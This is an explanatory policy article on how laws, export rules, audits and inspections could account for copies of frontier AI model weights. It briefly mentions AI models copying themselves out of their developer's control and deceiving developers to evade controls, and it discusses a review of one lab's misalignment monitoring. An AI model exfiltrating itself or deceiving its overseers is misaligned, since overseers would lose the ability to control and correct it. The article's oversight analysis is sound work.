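A company may replace the registry with another measure that achieves the same goal if it explains the choice to the AI Office. It may also phase in protections as a model becomes more capable. This flexibility is sensible for a company that already tracks copies through its encryption keys, but it makes it harder for an outsider to say that a company has broken the code.

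### Which models and threats does the code cover?

The code's security duties don't apply to a model if anyone can download a more capable one. RAND makes a similar exception for public models. Each stronger public model therefore exempts some closed models, and many retired ones are probably exempt already.

It can be hard to tell whether a model is exempt, because one model may be better at programming and worse at biology than another. Each version is also compared separately, so a 4-bit build that performs slightly worse than its 16-bit parent could in principle fall below the best public model while the parent stays above it. A lab would do better to keep both in its ledger until the parent is exempt.

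For a model that isn't exempt, the duty lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. To be sure it has deleted a model, a company has to know where every copy was, including backups and snapshots. It can use the registry of locations to find where to look, but a ledger of copies would let it confirm that none were left. Anthropic can't end the duty by deleting its released models, because it has promised to keep them.

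Each company names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, as well as outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The company must also name any other attackers it expects, which for a leading lab presumably means foreign intelligence services.

The code defines insider threats broadly. It covers disgruntled employees, senior managers, spies who get themselves hired, and AI models that try to copy themselves out. It also includes accidental leaks, so a forgotten public link like Microsoft's would count.

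### Who has signed, and what happens if they break the rules?

A copy of the European Commission's list from April 2026 has 28 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the registry. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. Many signatories are small companies whose models aren't powerful enough for the safety and security chapter to apply.

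Companies that haven't signed must still obey the AI Act if they offer such models in the EU. They can protect their weights in another way and don't have to call it a registry.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the Commission enforces the Act rather than the code, a gap in a registry would matter mainly as evidence that the company's protection was inadequate.

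### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

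The law doesn't require developers to count copies or keep a registry of them. A developer could comply with this part of it by describing its encryption and access rules, without explaining how it finds stray copies.

However, a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and it may not make materially false statements about doing so. If a lab wrote that it reconciled a ledger every month and then stopped, it could be breaking the law. This legal risk makes a lab's promises more credible, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave them out.

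The law also allows developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A lab could therefore describe its ledger accurately in the framework and redact most of that description.

Reporting rules are a larger gap. Under SB 53, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an engineer took a copy home and nobody was hurt, the lab wouldn't have to report it under that part of the definition. Another part covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, so it might apply if an AI system copied itself out. Developers have 15 days to report an incident. In the EU, Samwald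 and colleagues treat the exfiltration of weights as a serious breach in itself, which a company must report within five days.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions and requirements in the New York, Illinois, and California laws as nearly identical. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes storing a model among the possible sources of catastrophic risk, as California's law does, which makes clear that a model can be dangerous before anyone runs it. Neither New York nor Illinois appears to require a count of copies.

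The main addition in Illinois is a yearly audit by an independent outside party. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also lists stronger internal channels for whistleblowers. These could help a lab account for its copies, because an employee may know about an unregistered copy that scans have missed.

### Export controls on weights

For a few months in 2025, the United States seemed about to control the export of weights directly. That January, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created an export category called 4E091. The category covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials would normally have refused a license to export them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

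Companies could have avoided some of the licensing by running approved data centers. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) sets out the conditions, which were in some ways stricter than anything now in force. Operators would have had to store weights only in certain countries or facilities, on devices that no other organization used, and limit how much data each interface could send. If someone could have extracted the weights through an interface within six months, the operator could have offered only narrow functions there, such as answering questions or fine-tuning.

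For the 4-bit version of the trillion-weight model, the six-month threshold works out at

500 GB × 2 = 1,000 GB a year, or about 254,000 bits per second

An interface slower than that could have offered broader access. The threshold was ten times looser than RAND's 5% limit.

Under the rule, operators would also have reported twice a year how many advanced chips they had bought, moved and installed at each facility, and how many they had lost to damage, failure, relocation or resale. A nuclear plant's material balance has much the same entries. The rule had no equivalent for copies of weights, probably because officials already understood how to count chips.

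The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and removed most of it on November 19, 2026, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that category 4E091 is gone, so no export category is dedicated to model weights. US export law can still require companies to count chips, because an exception for chip manufacturing survived. Under its original terms, companies that use the exception must account for the chips entering and leaving each facility.

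Labs can't treat their weights as uncontrolled, though, because the Commerce Department can quickly restrict a particular model. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could receive its Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

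The department had used such letters before, mostly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. On June 26 Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 it withdrew the requirement for both models, in a letter that Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. In a statement that Willison (2026) posted, Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

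Most of the legal argument was about whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that ordinary use probably isn't an export, because users never see the weights. The Commerce Department might reply that users can train a rival model on the answers, but the essay calls that possibility too remote to count.

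According to the same essay, however, giving somebody direct access to the weights themselves probably does release technology. Mayer Brown also notes that Commerce can require a license for any item under its export rules if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

A lab should therefore record the country where each copy is, and be able to look up the nationality of everyone who can read it. If another letter arrived and covered weights, the lab would need to know within hours which copies were abroad and which foreign employees could open the domestic ones. It could find this by querying a good ledger. Otherwise, it might have to shut down its storage as abruptly as Anthropic shut down its models.

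The table compares the rules as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | Status | What it requires for weights | List of copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but the Commission enforces the law behind it | Encryption, access limits, alerts and other protections | A registry of devices and locations |
| California SB 53 | In force | A published description of security practices | No |
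| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Nearly the same as California | Apparently not |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Nearly the same, with yearly audits from 2028 | Apparently not |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | Never enforced, mostly removed in November 2026 | Approved storage sites and output limits | No, only a count of chips |

### What do the companies say?

The leading labs have published more about limiting access to weights and restricting what leaves their networks than about tracking copies.

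When Anthropic introduced stricter protections alongside Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that access to weights required two people's authorization. It had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, but it didn't publish the limit. OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that several people had to approve access to storage containing unreleased weights, and that its research network could send data only to approved internet addresses. OpenAI withheld details of how it detects intruders. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends a security level on RAND's scale for each dangerous capability.

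None of these three statements includes the number of copies, the date of an inventory or the number of stray copies the company has found. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the EU code, so each has presumably either built the registry or told the AI Office what it does instead, but the public can't tell which.

Labs have good reasons to keep some of this information private. A list of locations would help a thief, and a competitor might be able to work out from even a count of checkpoints how many large training runs a lab had completed. But a lab could publish a few figures that reveal very little, such as that in November it checked every entry in its register, found nine unregistered copies, explained eight and was still investigating one. Readers could compare those figures with the next month's.

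If labs published numbers like these, a lab that searched hard would report more stray copies than one that barely looked, and newspapers might describe the first as less secure. Labs would have to publish their scanners' detection rates alongside the discrepancies so that none could look more secure by searching badly.

### Who could check the account?

A lab can give full access most easily to its internal auditors, because they already work there and can see where copies are stored without that information leaving the lab. Samwald and colleagues recommend that whoever monitors these risks not also run research or products, and that a separate audit function report to the board or a similar body. This would help catch a careless storage team. It would work less well against senior managers who want a clean result, because the auditors depend on them for their jobs.

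Security certification brings in an outside assessor. ISO 27001, a widely used international standard, includes an inventory of information and related assets. But the company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, and its inventory might have a single line for "model weight storage." An assessor could confirm that the line existed and had an owner without counting the copies stored there. The AI Diffusion Rule would have gone somewhat further by requiring an annual outside check against the strict standard that cloud companies must meet to handle sensitive US government data.

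From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as a compliance audit that has no equivalent in California or New York. The audit rules cover the auditor's access to material as well as reporting, record-keeping and publication, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

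A compliance audit tests whether a lab does what it promised in its framework, so it can't be more demanding than those promises. If a lab states that it restricts access to weights, the auditor will probably examine the access rules. If the lab also states that it accounts for every copy, the auditor has to find a way to test that too. The most important decision about the Illinois audits may therefore be what the labs promise when they write their frameworks in 2027. The lab also hires the auditor, who may have an incentive to be lenient in order to be hired again.

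The penalties in Illinois are modest. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its annual revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that would be $1.5 billion, or 500 times the Illinois maximum.

The EU AI Office will see more than the public does. Before a company puts a model on the market, it normally has to send the office a report describing its security measures, the attackers those measures are meant to stop, and any measures it uses in place of those in the code. The company must also include reports from outside security reviewers, if they exist and confidentiality allows. For its most capable models, it generally has to update this report at least every six months.

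The report doesn't have to include the registry. The office can ask for evidence that a company is following the code, but it would have to know what to ask for. It might also learn little about the weights of a model that a lab uses only internally, because the security duties apply during development but the report isn't due until the model's release. Companies may also remove information from the report when national security law requires it, so a copy on a classified American network, like the one at Los Alamos, could be missing from everything the office receives.

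### What outsiders learn from withheld evidence

In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

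METR saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public report. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A review of a ledger would face the same difficulty, though the earlier review wasn't about theft or copies of weights. The most informative evidence would be the list of discrepancies, such as an unencrypted copy in a temporary folder, a missing drive, or six hours without logs. Labs also have the strongest security reasons to withhold these details. A lab could truthfully say in a public summary that it investigates every discrepancy, even if the full list showed that it had closed half of them without an explanation.

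Anthropic deserves some credit for giving a critical reviewer material that made the company look worse. A lab that gave reviewers only the public version would get a more flattering review, so readers need to know what a reviewer saw before they can judge the conclusions.

A reviewer of a ledger would also need to control the order of events, because a lab that learns which systems will be examined can clean them up beforehand. It would be better for the lab to first give the reviewer a hash of the whole ledger, which fixes its contents. The reviewer would then choose the systems and watch the scans run. The lab could keep most locations secret, because the reviewer would need to see only the entries for the chosen systems, with cryptographic proofs that they belong to the ledger.

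### Could countries check each other?

Governments might one day agree to limit who holds a dangerous model, and would then want to check each other's compliance. The most practical agreement would confine the weights to a few declared sites. The buildings and power use of large data centers make them hard to hide, so declaring them would reveal little. Inspectors could guard the entrances, seal equipment and limit outgoing data. They wouldn't need an exact count of the copies inside, since any copy found elsewhere would be a violation.

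Suppose a country wanted to prove only how many copies it had and keep the sites secret. It could give inspectors a hash of its list and say that the list had 50 entries. The inspectors would pick five at random, and the country would reveal those entries and let them visit the sites. This could show that the listed copies were real, but it couldn't rule out a fifty-first copy, because a country that wanted to cheat would leave it off the list. Each visit would also reveal a location.

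Inspectors would have to recognize the model without being able to steal it. Researchers on nuclear disarmament have designed devices for a similar problem, which measure a warhead and display only whether it matches a declared type. A sealed computer could likewise run a lineage test on a file and report only "match" or "no match." Each country would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the computer, which would need to be wiped or destroyed afterward because it had read the weights.

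Some proposals concentrate on chips because no inspector could search a whole country for a file that fits on a portable drive. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that advanced chips occasionally record what weights they have in memory, in a form inspectors could check later. The chips' owner would have to show which training run produced those weights. Authorities would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large unregistered stock.

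Shavit designed this to detect forbidden training, which occupies many chips at once. It would be much less effective against a single hidden copy. Suppose a country has a million registered chips, and inspectors want a 95% chance of examining at least one that took part in a violation. If the violation used 1,000 chips, they would need to examine about 3,000 chosen at random. If it was a stolen 4-bit copy running on just eight chips, inspectors would need to examine about 312,000. A copy that nobody was running would leave no trace on any chip.

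Countries could probably verify a ban on training or using a model at large scale long before they could verify how many copies of it exist. An agreement that depended on the number of copies would require the weights to have been confined from the start, with inspectors present before any copy could leave. If a model had already spent a year on ordinary servers, inspectors could confirm where the declared copies were, but not that there were no others.
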